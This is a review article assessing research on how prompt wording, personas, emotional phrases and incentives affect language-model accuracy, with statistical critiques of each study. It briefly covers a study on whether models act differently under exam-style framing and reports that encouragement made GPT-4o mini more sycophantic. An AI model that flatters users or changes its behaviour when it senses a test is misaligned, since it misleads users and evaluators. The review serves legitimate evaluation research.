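A prompt can also present the same question as part of an exam or as an everyday request. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared these framings on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at medium and high reasoning settings. The exam-style prompts used the language of grading and asked the model to show its work. The everyday prompts casually asked for just the answer.

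On maths problems, with 50 runs per condition, the exam style made the model's reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer. Only the exam-style prompts asked for steps, so the extra length does not show that the model recognised a test. The exam style also produced one more right answer at medium reasoning and six more at high. Six more is a gain of 12 percentage points, but the standard error of such a difference can be as large as 10 points. On 19 code-repair tasks at high reasoning, the exam style raised the share of answers in the required wrapper by 26 percentage points but did not change the share that passed the checks on the code itself.

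Ahmed and colleagues then varied the incentive. One prompt praised caution and the other praised confident, concise answers. At high reasoning, accuracy was 0.792 with praise for caution and 0.667 with praise for confidence. Each condition had 24 runs, so these figures stand for 19 and 16 right answers. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.792 \times 0.208}{24} + \frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{24}} \approx 0.127$$

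The difference is 0.125, slightly less than one standard error. Matching the runs problem by problem would not make it statistically significant. Even in the most favourable case, where three answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. At medium reasoning, the score was 15 out of 24 with both prompts.

Other comparisons in the study had gaps of similar size in both directions. Telling the model that someone would review its reasoning led to one fewer right answer at medium reasoning and two more at high. Exam-style headers in Urdu gained two right answers and lost three. Ahmed and colleagues treat the three-answer gain from praising caution as a modest benefit and the three-answer loss with Urdu headers as a possible risk, but random variation would explain both. They fixed the random seed so that others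 can reproduce each run exactly, but another seed could have produced different answers.

The effect on tone is more believable because the prompt directly encouraged it. The model hedged in three or four of 24 answers with praise for caution, and in one with praise for confidence. It gave four confident wrong answers in the first case and eight in the second. These counts are also small.

### Newer models

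The largest published effects come from old models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle formatting changes to prompts that contained worked examples shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of edits they report the drop under the most harmful edit, which makes the numbers larger than a typical edit would. Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt cost the small Llama 3.1 8B 21.6 points, but only 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. Typos, split words and similar damage were still harmful to all three, costing 9.4, 6.5 and 9.3 points. Stronger models thus seem to have mostly got over meaningless padding, while corrupted words remain a problem. (GPT-5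 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it more fragile.)

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording instead of from some questions being harder than others. Let $q_i$ be the share of wordings under which the model gets question $i$ right, and $p$ its overall accuracy. For a single benchmark,

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{\text{average of } q_i(1-q_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

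Brittleness is 0 if the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. It is 1 if the model is equally likely to get any question right and whether it does depends only on the wording. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 0.25, and most of the open models scored about 0.5. Because the team ran each prompt once, these values include any run-to-run randomness and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

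Changing the prompt made almost no difference in another study, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt contained only the question, another added an expert persona and a method for working through the options, and the third required a single-letter answer. On the three prompts, in that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. These models were so close to a perfect score that no prompt could have raised it much, though a harmful one could have lowered it. Ku also left the questions intact, whereas the most damaging edits in *Brittlebench* changed words within the questions.

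In Ku's data, an apparent effect of prompt wording nearly disappeared on a larger set of questions. On a first set of 77 questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53% with the bare question, 60% with the expert prompt and 70% with the demand for a letter, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

Format can matter more when a task is close to the limit of what a model can do. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recalled facts about an invented universe when the facts were formatted as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Recall stayed near perfect in every format up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (word pieces). Beyond that it fell sharply, and for one model the gap between the best and worst formats reached 48 points. No format was best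 throughout, and one model's best format could be another's worst. Near their limits, the models mostly refused to answer instead of inventing facts.

Wording also still affects results on tasks without a single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent, using a baseline prompt and five rewordings that swap terms such as "imagine" and "picture". Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across wordings, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude led on four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra on two. Each rewording had only ten responses, so some of these differences are noise. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled job tasks as exposed to automation or not, and rewording the system prompt changed between 11% and 16% of the labels.

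Worst-case figures can exaggerate the effect of wording. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, rewrote maths and general-knowledge questions in about 20 ways each and tested eight open models on them. GPT-OSS-20B got 94.8% of the school maths problems right as originally worded, but only 38.0% right in every version. The lower figure doesn't show that any one wording reduces the model's score to 38%, because a model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each of 20 versions would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Some of the rewrites may also have been harder than the originals. Language models wrote and checked them, and Thakur and colleagues did not measure how well those checks agree with human judgment.

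### Judging personas and incentives against this noise

These effects make a single score a noisy measurement, but the noise is as consistent with the shared-skill account as with its rivals. Typos could lower a score because the model misreads the question, which the shared-skill account allows, or because they suggest a careless writer who would also make mistakes in the answer, as the simulated-writer account holds. To separate these explanations, researchers need edits that disrupt the text equally but imply different things about the writer or the goal.

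The near-ties that the surface-cue account relies on also cannot explain every flip. Thakur and colleagues found that rewording overturned even answers that models had been confident about, and that the most harmful kinds of rewording were largely the same across the eight models. Some wordings may just be harder for language models to read.

A persona or incentive study can use irrelevant edits as a control. Suppose researchers add 19 different irrelevant lines to the same questions, each about as long as the expert line. If the expert line affects the model no differently from the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. The tip offers to ChatGPT would fail even a much easier version of this test, since adding a space to the prompt scored higher than all four. With Llama 2 7B, the 1-dollar, 10-dollar and 100-dollar tips scored higher than every greeting and rewording that Salinas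 and Morstatter tried, but the low baseline scores suggest that the tips mostly made its answers usable. The control therefore works best when the marking accepts a right answer in any format. It also works best when the irrelevant lines go to the same model on the same questions, because a two-point change would be remarkable for GPT-5 on the law school test but ordinary for Llama 2.

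## Controlled tests of expert and other personas

### Experts compared with other experts

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that compared personas with one another instead of with a plain prompt. The researchers put "If you were a" and the name of a persona into the prompts for several tasks. They tested ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot.

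In one task, Vicuna chose ten times between two options with different average rewards. Its total reward increased as the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, and stayed about the same from 20 to 60. In another task, the models described 196 types of car without naming them, and an image-recognition system used the descriptions to identify the cars in photographs. It was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT played a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it played a 20-year-old. A toddler would describe cars badly, so the 4% may just reflect how well ChatGPT followed the instruction.

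Salewski and colleagues tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Each model answered as an expert in the question's subject, as experts in related subjects and as experts in unrelated ones. Both models did best as the expert in the question's subject and worst as experts in unrelated subjects. This held in all four of the benchmark's broad fields.

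These results don't show that an expert persona helps, because every run used a persona. Suppose a model scores 60% on economics questions as an economist and 52% as a poet. If it scores 52% with no persona, the economist persona raised the score by 8 points. If it scores 60% with no persona, the economist persona had no effect and the poet persona lowered the score by 8 points. If it scores 62% with no persona, both personas lowered the score.

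The closest thing to a baseline was an average over four "neutral" personas: "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". ChatGPT did about as well with these as with expert personas from related subjects. But "average student" is hardly neutral, because it suggests a level of ability.

A title such as "high school computer science expert" also names the question's subject, which might improve the answers whatever the persona. Salewski and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with MMLU's standard prompt, which always names the subject. Accuracy rose overall and the ranking of the expert personas stayed the same, so the subject hint does not fully explain the results.

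### The null result across 162 roles

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that included a role with a baseline that had none. They tested 162 roles, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and friend, on 2,410 MMLU questions. The models were open models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Some prompts told the model that it had the role, and others told it that it was talking to someone who did.

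When results were pooled across models, no role did significantly better than the plain question, and some did worse. No role significantly changed the performance of two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. Roles that matched the question's field did only about 0.4 percentage points better than roles that did not.

Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised the score considerably. When they tried to choose the role in advance, for instance by training a classifier on some of the questions, they did little better than picking one at random. Random variation in the answers would also produce the hindsight gain, so the gain doesn't show that each question has a right expert. If a model has a 2% chance of getting a question right under any given role, and the roles act independently, at least one of 162 roles will produce the right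 answer 96% of the time.

The prompts in this test asked for only the answer, according to the table of earlier studies in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. If a role helps mainly by improving the reasoning a model writes before answering, the test would have missed the benefit.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested a different set of 162 personas, which included nationalities, religions, political views and levels of education as well as jobs. As a control, they also tested 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant", to show how far scores move when only the wording changes. On all seven models and every dataset, scores varied more across the personas than across the rewordings. Some of the extra spread comes from testing more personas than rewordings, because the highest and lowest of 162 random results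 will be about 30% further apart than the highest and lowest of 30. But that effect is far too small to explain the largest gap, which was 38.6 points between GPT-3.5's best and worst personas on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Averaged over three benchmarks, GPT-3.5's gap was 20.8 points, while GPT-4's was 4.6, the smallest of the seven.

As might be expected, the average MMLU score across models also rose with the persona's level of education. Expert personas did relatively better as the questions became more specialised, and the best one beat the plain prompt in law, computer science and psychology, though not in health. But looking only at the best of several personas overstates their benefit. In computer science, the three technology personas ranked about 23rd on average, while the plain prompt ranked 22nd. Across all of MMLU, the plain prompt ranked first.

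### Three measures of a persona's effect

In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues first defined how personas should affect a model's score. An expert persona should not lower it, irrelevant details should not change it, and a relevant trait such as education should move it in the expected direction. They then tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics.

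Let $A(p)$ be a model's accuracy on a task with persona $p$, and $A(\varnothing)$ its accuracy with no persona. The advantage of an expert persona is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(p) = A(p) - A(\varnothing)$$

and should be zero or more. For irrelevant details they used twelve first names and six favourite colours, each in a sentence such as "Your favorite color is green." Their robustness measure is the worst result in such a group $I$:

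$$\mathrm{Rob} = \min_{p \in I} \mathrm{Adv}(p)$$

It should be zero. The third measure, which they call fidelity, is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. It compares the expected order of the personas with the order of their scores, one pair at a time. If $C$ pairs are in the expected order, $D$ pairs are reversed and there are $n$ personas without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a model scores 61% as someone with a primary education, 64% with a high school education, 63% with a college education and 66% with a graduate education. Of the six possible pairs of personas, five are in the expected order and one, high school and college, is reversed, so $\tau$ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means every pair is in the expected order, and −1 means every pair is reversed.

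Kendall's $\tau$ does not measure the size of the differences, so scores of 61.0%, 61.1%, 61.2% and 61.3% would give a perfect 1. With only three personas, a random order is also perfect one time in six. Luz de Araujo and colleagues guarded against this by resampling the answers 10,000 times and counting a correlation only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

#### Mostly harmless experts

Depending on the model and the kind of expert, expert personas were harmless or helpful in 78% to 100% of the tasks. "Harmless" means that the test found no significant loss. The smallest task has only 200 logic puzzles, so a score on it can have a standard error of over 3 points, and some real losses of a few points probably count as harmless. Llama-3.1-70B did best. Experts that another model had tailored to each question never significantly harmed its performance, and one kind of tailored expert improved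 it on 37% of the tasks. With very specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22% of the tasks and gained accuracy on half as many.

The tailored experts produced the clearest gains, but their descriptions also contained information about the task. For each question, a language model wrote three increasingly specialised personas, such as an expert in mathematics, in geometry, and in computing the area of a circle. The last of these nearly states the method to use. One of the example personas given to the writing model was an expert in applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is what that task requires. Such hints could improve a model's answers without the model imitating a more competent writer. The fixed experts, which only named the field, produced no significant gain when the researchers pooled all models and tasks.

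The effect of expert personas also varied by subject, fairly consistently across models. They improved performance or made no difference in history, but lowered it or made no difference in physics and engineering.

#### Names and favourite colours

Irrelevant details lowered performance more. A name or a favourite colour could reduce a model's score on a task by almost 30 points. The worst name or colour made a significant difference on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model.

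Taking the worst of several results exaggerates the effect, as it did in the rewording studies. If colours did nothing and the six results were independent, at least one colour would still fall significantly below the baseline in about 14% of tasks. That matches the lowest figure, for Qwen2.5-3B with colours. But chance can't explain 59%, and names and colours also lowered average accuracy, not just the worst result. Marking errors may account for part of the loss. A program searched each reply for the answer, and if a model started chatting about its favourite colour, it could have given the right answer in a form the program missed.

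Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant traits, or having it answer without a persona and then revise the answer, helped only the two models with at least 70 billion parameters and made the smaller ones worse.

With the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's level of education, as expected, in 51% to 88% of tasks, while the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. Across all the models, each extra level of education added 0.7 points of accuracy. Each step towards expertise in the right field added 0.2 points, and each step towards greater specialisation added 0.8.

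### Lower knowledge scores and more refusals

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six open models, five of which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, with eight expert personas and four others, such as a "safety monitor". They tested each persona at several lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150.

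Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the short one and 66.3% with the long one. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so this is well beyond sampling error. These figures are close to those for Qwen2.5-7B in the paper's main results, where other models reacted very differently:

| Model | MMLU, no persona | Matched persona | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
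| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Some other scores rose. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick models into harmful replies, the long safety-monitor persona increased refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals across 79 prompts. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades replies from 1 to 10, long expert personas raised the score in five of eight categories. The largest gains were 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions. Writing and role-play also rose, while coding fell by 0.65. Each category has only ten questions, and the stated margins on its score are often about half a point, so several of these changes could be noise.

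#### Instruction-following mode

Hu and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because models learn facts in pre-training but learn style, format and refusal in post-training. In their view, a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which helps with style, format and refusal but interferes with recalling facts. They point out that longer personas lowered MMLU scores more and improved refusals more, and that both effects were larger in models trained more heavily to obey system prompts.

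Hu and colleagues' own results don't fit this explanation neatly. With matched personas, Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score fell in all eight categories, including role-play (from 8.60 to 7.05) and writing (from 8.05 to 7.45), where the explanation predicts gains. The refusals can also be explained without a special mode. Besides assigning a role, the long safety-monitor text tells the model to maintain firm boundaries against harmful content, which is an instruction to refuse. The researchers did not look inside the models for such a mode.

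The MMLU losses may also partly reflect the scoring method. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D instead of reading the models' answers. Hua and colleagues had found this method very sensitive to the prompt template. It does not depend on the format of a reply, but a long persona can shift the probabilities without removing any knowledge.

Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest that this happened. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8% with a persona that described a highly capable and helpful assistant instead of an expert in the field. The same text lowered accuracy by only 6 points in another group of subjects. The persona is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of economics and psychology. The model may have favoured one answer letter, which would give 21.8% if that letter was right slightly less than a quarter of the time. The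 below-chance score is therefore poor evidence that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them.

#### More text of any kind

The two DeepSeek-R1 models in the table are reasoning-distilled, meaning their developers trained them on reasoning written by a larger model. On MT-Bench, almost any persona improved their scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it suited the question. Hu and colleagues think the added text itself improves these models' scores by strengthening their chain of reasoning.

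The same idea might explain much of the other models' lower scores. In the MMLU results, the matched persona was always within 3 points of the average of all twelve, so the content of the persona mattered much less than having one. The short persona is harder to explain this way, since five tokens lowered the score by 3.6 points. All twelve prompts gave the model a persona, though, so the comparison can't separate the effect of playing a role from the effect of extra text. Separating them would require equally long prompts without a persona.

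### Separating expertise from added text

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, ran a similar comparison with much longer prompts on a recent model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He tested profiles that tell a model how to work like a scientist in a particular profession. A typical profile has about 2,500 words on methods, software, common mistakes and reporting standards. Each question came with one of five system prompts: "You are a helpful assistant", the profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour, a profile from an unrelated field, or the matching profile.

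Across 4,488 questions from nine science tests, the matching profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. Its differences from the other prompts imply that the one-sentence role scored about 0.1 points below the baseline, the unrelated profile, written for the wrong science, 0.3 below and the general guide 0.3 above. Neither profile therefore had a measurable effect on the score. All the long prompts made answers more expensive. With the matching profile, the model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens, and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

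On one benchmark in the study, failed connections to the model made the persona effect look much larger than it was. Calls failed so often with the short baseline prompt that the model answered only 54.0% of the questions correctly on the first pass, compared with 71.6% with the profile. The other long prompts were about as reliable as the profile. After Kassis repeated the failed calls, the scores were 71.4% and 72.2%, so the apparent gain from expertise fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

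On 60 harder problems that required analysing biological data with software tools, the profile lowered the success rate from 56.7% to 46.7%. Kassis stopped any run that used too many tokens or took too long. The profile counted against the token limit at every step, and 88 of 180 runs with the profile hit a limit, compared with 61 at baseline. Among the first-round runs that finished, 87.9% succeeded with the profile and 87.8% without it. Those runs may have been on easier problems, so the profile may still have harmed the model's reasoning, but the results show how a persona can reduce measured performance by using up limited tokens.

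Kassis works at K-Dense, which publishes the profiles, so he had little reason to look for a null result. But his test covers only one model at a low reasoning setting, on questions with fixed answers. A profile might help more with designing a study, where its advice on controls and common mistakes would be more relevant.

### Open-ended answers

Expert personas do affect grades when a task has no single right answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them. A simple expert prompt raised the average score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05, and the average over six qualities barely changed. Longer, more specific roles increased both effects. These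 roles scored slightly higher than the plain prompt on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and lower on requests for explanations, such as how interest rates affect inflation.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, extended this to newer models. They took real conversations in which a user gave a chatbot a role and a task, and made two versions of each request, with and without the role. Both versions included the same extra instructions, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. Eight models then held short conversations with a simulated user.

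| Model | Judged depth of expertise | Following the extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 points | −20.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 points | −29.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 points | −17.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 points | −28.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 points | −30.1 points |

The gain in depth was largest for Qwen models, and the main judge was also a Qwen model. To check for possible bias, Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models regrade 200 pairs, and all three still found more depth with the persona. The gain also remained after controlling for answer length. The judges disagreed on whether personas made the answers more correct, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy.

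The fall in instruction-following is the more striking result because every model showed it and a program checked the answers. Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the text and less for rules about its outer structure. In one example, the prompt asked for a hospital guideline on heart failure without any commas. The model wrote a generic guideline that obeyed the rule when given a plain prompt, and a more expert one that broke it when given a cardiologist persona. It may have been imitating real cardiologists, who use commas, or it may have included more content, which was harder to fit within the rules. The decline did not depend on the length of the answers, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

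### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What counted as success | Effect of an expert persona, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Open, up to 72B | Right option, answer only | None, or a small loss |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Open, 2B to 72B | Right answer in the reply | No significant loss on most tasks, some gains |
| Hu and colleagues | Open, mostly 7B to 8B | Most probable letter | Losses of 1 to 22 points |
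| Kassis | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Right final answer | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Grades from another model | More depth, less clarity |
| Ji and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.4 | Grades, and a program for the instructions | More depth for most, less obedience for all |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they scored. Personas change how an answer reads, which graders often reward, but they rarely change which option a model picks. The large losses that Hu and colleagues found are the exception, most likely because of their scoring method. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions, using 162 roles of a few words each, and found that none had a significant effect. The main difference is that Zheng and colleagues asked the model for an answer, while Hu and colleagues compared letter probabilities after showing it five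 worked examples.

Some positive results come from changing two things at once. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports 12–44% higher accuracy across 20 models and seven benchmarks for prompts that combine a role with step-by-step reasoning. The combined gain doesn't show how much the role contributed. The same paper cites earlier work in which a "helpful mathematician" role, also combined with step-by-step reasoning, brought no improvement and sometimes hurt performance.

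Most of the studies that measured accuracy used open models from 2023 or 2024, many of them small. There is less evidence on newer models, but it suggests little or no gain in accuracy. Kassis found none with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in Ku's law school test an expert prompt made almost no difference to GPT-5, a 2025 model that already had a nearly perfect score. Neither result rules out an effect on the most capable models of late 2026, or on problems that those models only sometimes solve.

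### How the three accounts fared

The shared-skill account predicted that an expert persona would change little, because correct answers are already the goal. The accuracy studies mostly support this. The account can also explain the results for simulated children, since asking for a toddler's description of a car changes the goal. Names and favourite colours are harder to explain, because they lowered accuracy on average without changing the goal or indicating ability. A defender could attribute this to interference, like the damage from typos, but the account doesn't predict it.

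That result is consistent with the surface-cue account, and so is the failure to predict which role would help with which question. But personas spread the scores much more widely than 30 rewordings of "helpful assistant" did, and several models ranked levels of education in roughly the right order. Neither finding would be expected if only incidental wording mattered.

The simulated-writer account predicted that order. It also predicted that expert personas would add almost nothing to an assistant that already answers as an expert, as in the earlier mixture example, so the null results are only weak evidence against it. The losses are stronger evidence against it. On that account, expert personas should not have hurt several models in physics and engineering, and the mathematician persona should not have cut Mistral-7B's grade for mathematics from 9.05 to 6.10, since it included an instruction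 to double-check every calculation.

The effects in the predicted direction were also much smaller than they would be if the model performed at its character's level. A lawyer should do far worse than a physicist on physics questions, but each step towards the right field raised the score by only a fraction of a point. Each level of education added 0.7 points, so the five steps from an uneducated person to a graduate add up to 3.5 points. Real people at those two levels would be much further apart on a test of university physics and law.

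## Controlled tests of encouragement, rewards and stated stakes

Telling a model that an answer matters gives it no new role and no information about the question. If its score rises anyway, it was probably performing below its ability, or the extra words changed its output for reasons unrelated to their meaning. An early test of such phrases reported relative gains of 8% and 115%, but both figures come from picking the best of 11 phrases after seeing the results. Later tests on questions with right answers have mostly found changes close to zero. Encouragement has a much larger effect on writing, where it is harder to identify what has improved.

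### EmotionPrompt

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 phrases inspired by psychological theories and added them, one at a time, to the end of a prompt. They called the method EmotionPrompt. Some phrases state what is at stake ("This is very important to my career"), some express doubt ("You'd better be sure") and some encourage ("Take pride in your work and give it your best"). Two also change the task by asking for a confidence score, and the longer of these includes the career line and asks for a brief explanation of the answer.

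The researchers tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on two sets of tasks. Instruction Induction has 24 mostly simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or giving the plural of a word. The 21 tasks from BIG-Bench are harder, and their scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for human experts. For both sets, the researchers used instructions written by people and instructions written by a program called APE. These are the average scores of the six models:

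| Tasks and instructions | Plain prompt | Average of the 11 phrases | Best phrase | Relative gain with the best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, by people | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, by APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, by people, with five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, by APE, with five examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
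| BIG-Bench, by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 212.6% |

Li and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their headline gains of 8.00% and 115%, but these match the averages of the first four percentages and the last two, respectively. Both gains therefore depend on the best phrase. If all 11 phrases worked equally well and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still typically score about 1.6 standard deviations above their average.

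The average gain across phrases is a fairer guide to what a user could expect. On Instruction Induction, it was about 2 points when the prompt included examples and almost zero when it didn't. Without examples, and with human-written instructions, the phrases on average raised Vicuna's score from 44.9 to 50.6 but lowered GPT-4's from 80.8 to 79.0.

The 115% figure is large mostly because the baseline was only 2.39, barely above guessing. Even with the best phrase, the models scored lower on APE's instructions than on human-written instructions without an emotional phrase. ChatGPT's score on APE's instructions, for example, rose from 5.1 to 18.0 with the phrase, but it scored 20.1 on the human-written ones without it. The phrase may have made up for poor instructions. The most effective phrase on BIG-Bench was the long one that asks for an explanation, so its emotional content may not be why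 it helped. The career line on its own did best on Instruction Induction and poorly on BIG-Bench.

Li and colleagues also report more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, the benchmark about common misconceptions. Averaged across the phrases, ChatGPT's answers became more truthful (from 75% to 80%) and more informative (from 53% to 68%). Vicuna's truthfulness rose from 77% to 82%, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%. One phrase made Vicuna's answers 100% truthful and 0% informative, which a model can achieve by never giving a definite answer.

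When 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 open-ended questions, they scored the answers 10.9% higher on average if the prompt included an emotional phrase. GPT-4 wrote only one answer to each question with each kind of prompt. With so many raters, the scores for those 60 answers are precise, but they don't show how much the scores would differ for another set of answers.

### Six emotions on six benchmarks

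In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They put a short sentence before each question to express the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They compared the results for each emotion with those for the plain question.

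Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On school maths problems, three of the four models scored between 93.9% and 95.0% without an emotional sentence. Adding one changed their scores by less than half a point, which is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.6 points. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, lost up to 1.8 points, with the largest drop for anger. Paraphrasing the problem lowered all four models' scores more, by between 1.3 and 7.8 points, although some paraphrases may have made the problems harder.

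Stronger emotional wording had little more effect than mild wording. On medical exam questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a small difference and didn't always lower the score. In a smaller test with one model and 219 questions, emotional sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o.

The effects varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The same emotion could help one model and hurt another. A model might treat "I feel utterly heartbroken over this situation" as a clue about the people in the question, which it would be very unlikely to do in a maths problem. The sentence would then change the content of the task rather than the model's motivation.

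#### Choosing an emotion for each question

Even if each emotion's gains and losses cancel out, choosing the emotion for each question could raise the score. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 questions, a happy sentence corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 20 right ones, while a fearful sentence does the same to a different 40. Using either sentence on every question leaves the total score unchanged. But someone who knew these effects in advance could use each sentence only on the 20 questions it corrects, which would add 40 right answers, or 4 percentage points.

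Zhao and colleagues trained a small network, EmotionRL, to pick an emotion for each question based on the question's meaning. The network learned from records of which emotions led to a right answer on each training question. On new questions from five benchmarks, it did at least as well as the average emotion and often better.

This result is better than that of Zheng and colleagues, whose predictions of the best role for each question barely beat a random choice. However, a network can beat the average emotion without matching emotions to questions. If anger lowers the score on some benchmark by 3 points and the other five emotions have no effect, the average loss is half a point, and a network can recover it just by learning to avoid anger. A fairer baseline would be the single emotion that did best on the training questions.

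The experiment also doesn't test a network that chooses among six neutral sentences. Such a network could improve results too if the sentences changed different answers, so the gain doesn't show that emotion caused it.

#### Encouragement and sycophancy

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini, using wording that ranged from mild to extreme. They report that positive wording made the model more accurate but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

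The accuracy gains were small. Human-written encouragement raised the score from 91% to 93%, human-written joy added 1.6 points, and anger and insecurity changed almost nothing. The baseline prompt, which contained no emotional text, scored between 89% and 93% across the study's eight comparisons. The researchers ran no significance tests, and a gain of 2 points could easily be noise.

In the sycophancy test, GPT-4o mini commented on arguments, maths solutions and poems, with and without the emotional text, and then judged which of its two comments was more positive. A result of 50% means no difference. Encouragement written by GPT-4o mini itself made the comments more positive in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the type of work. Encouragement written by people, which produced the largest accuracy gain, did not make the comments more positive overall, with results from 39% to 53%.

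More positive feedback is also not necessarily sycophantic. Praising a wrong solution would be, but the measure doesn't account for the quality of the work. Since GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, the results may not carry over to other models.

### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

A promised reward might fail to improve performance because the model has no preference for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, addressed this by measuring which outcomes a model prefers, then offering the preferred outcomes as rewards. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

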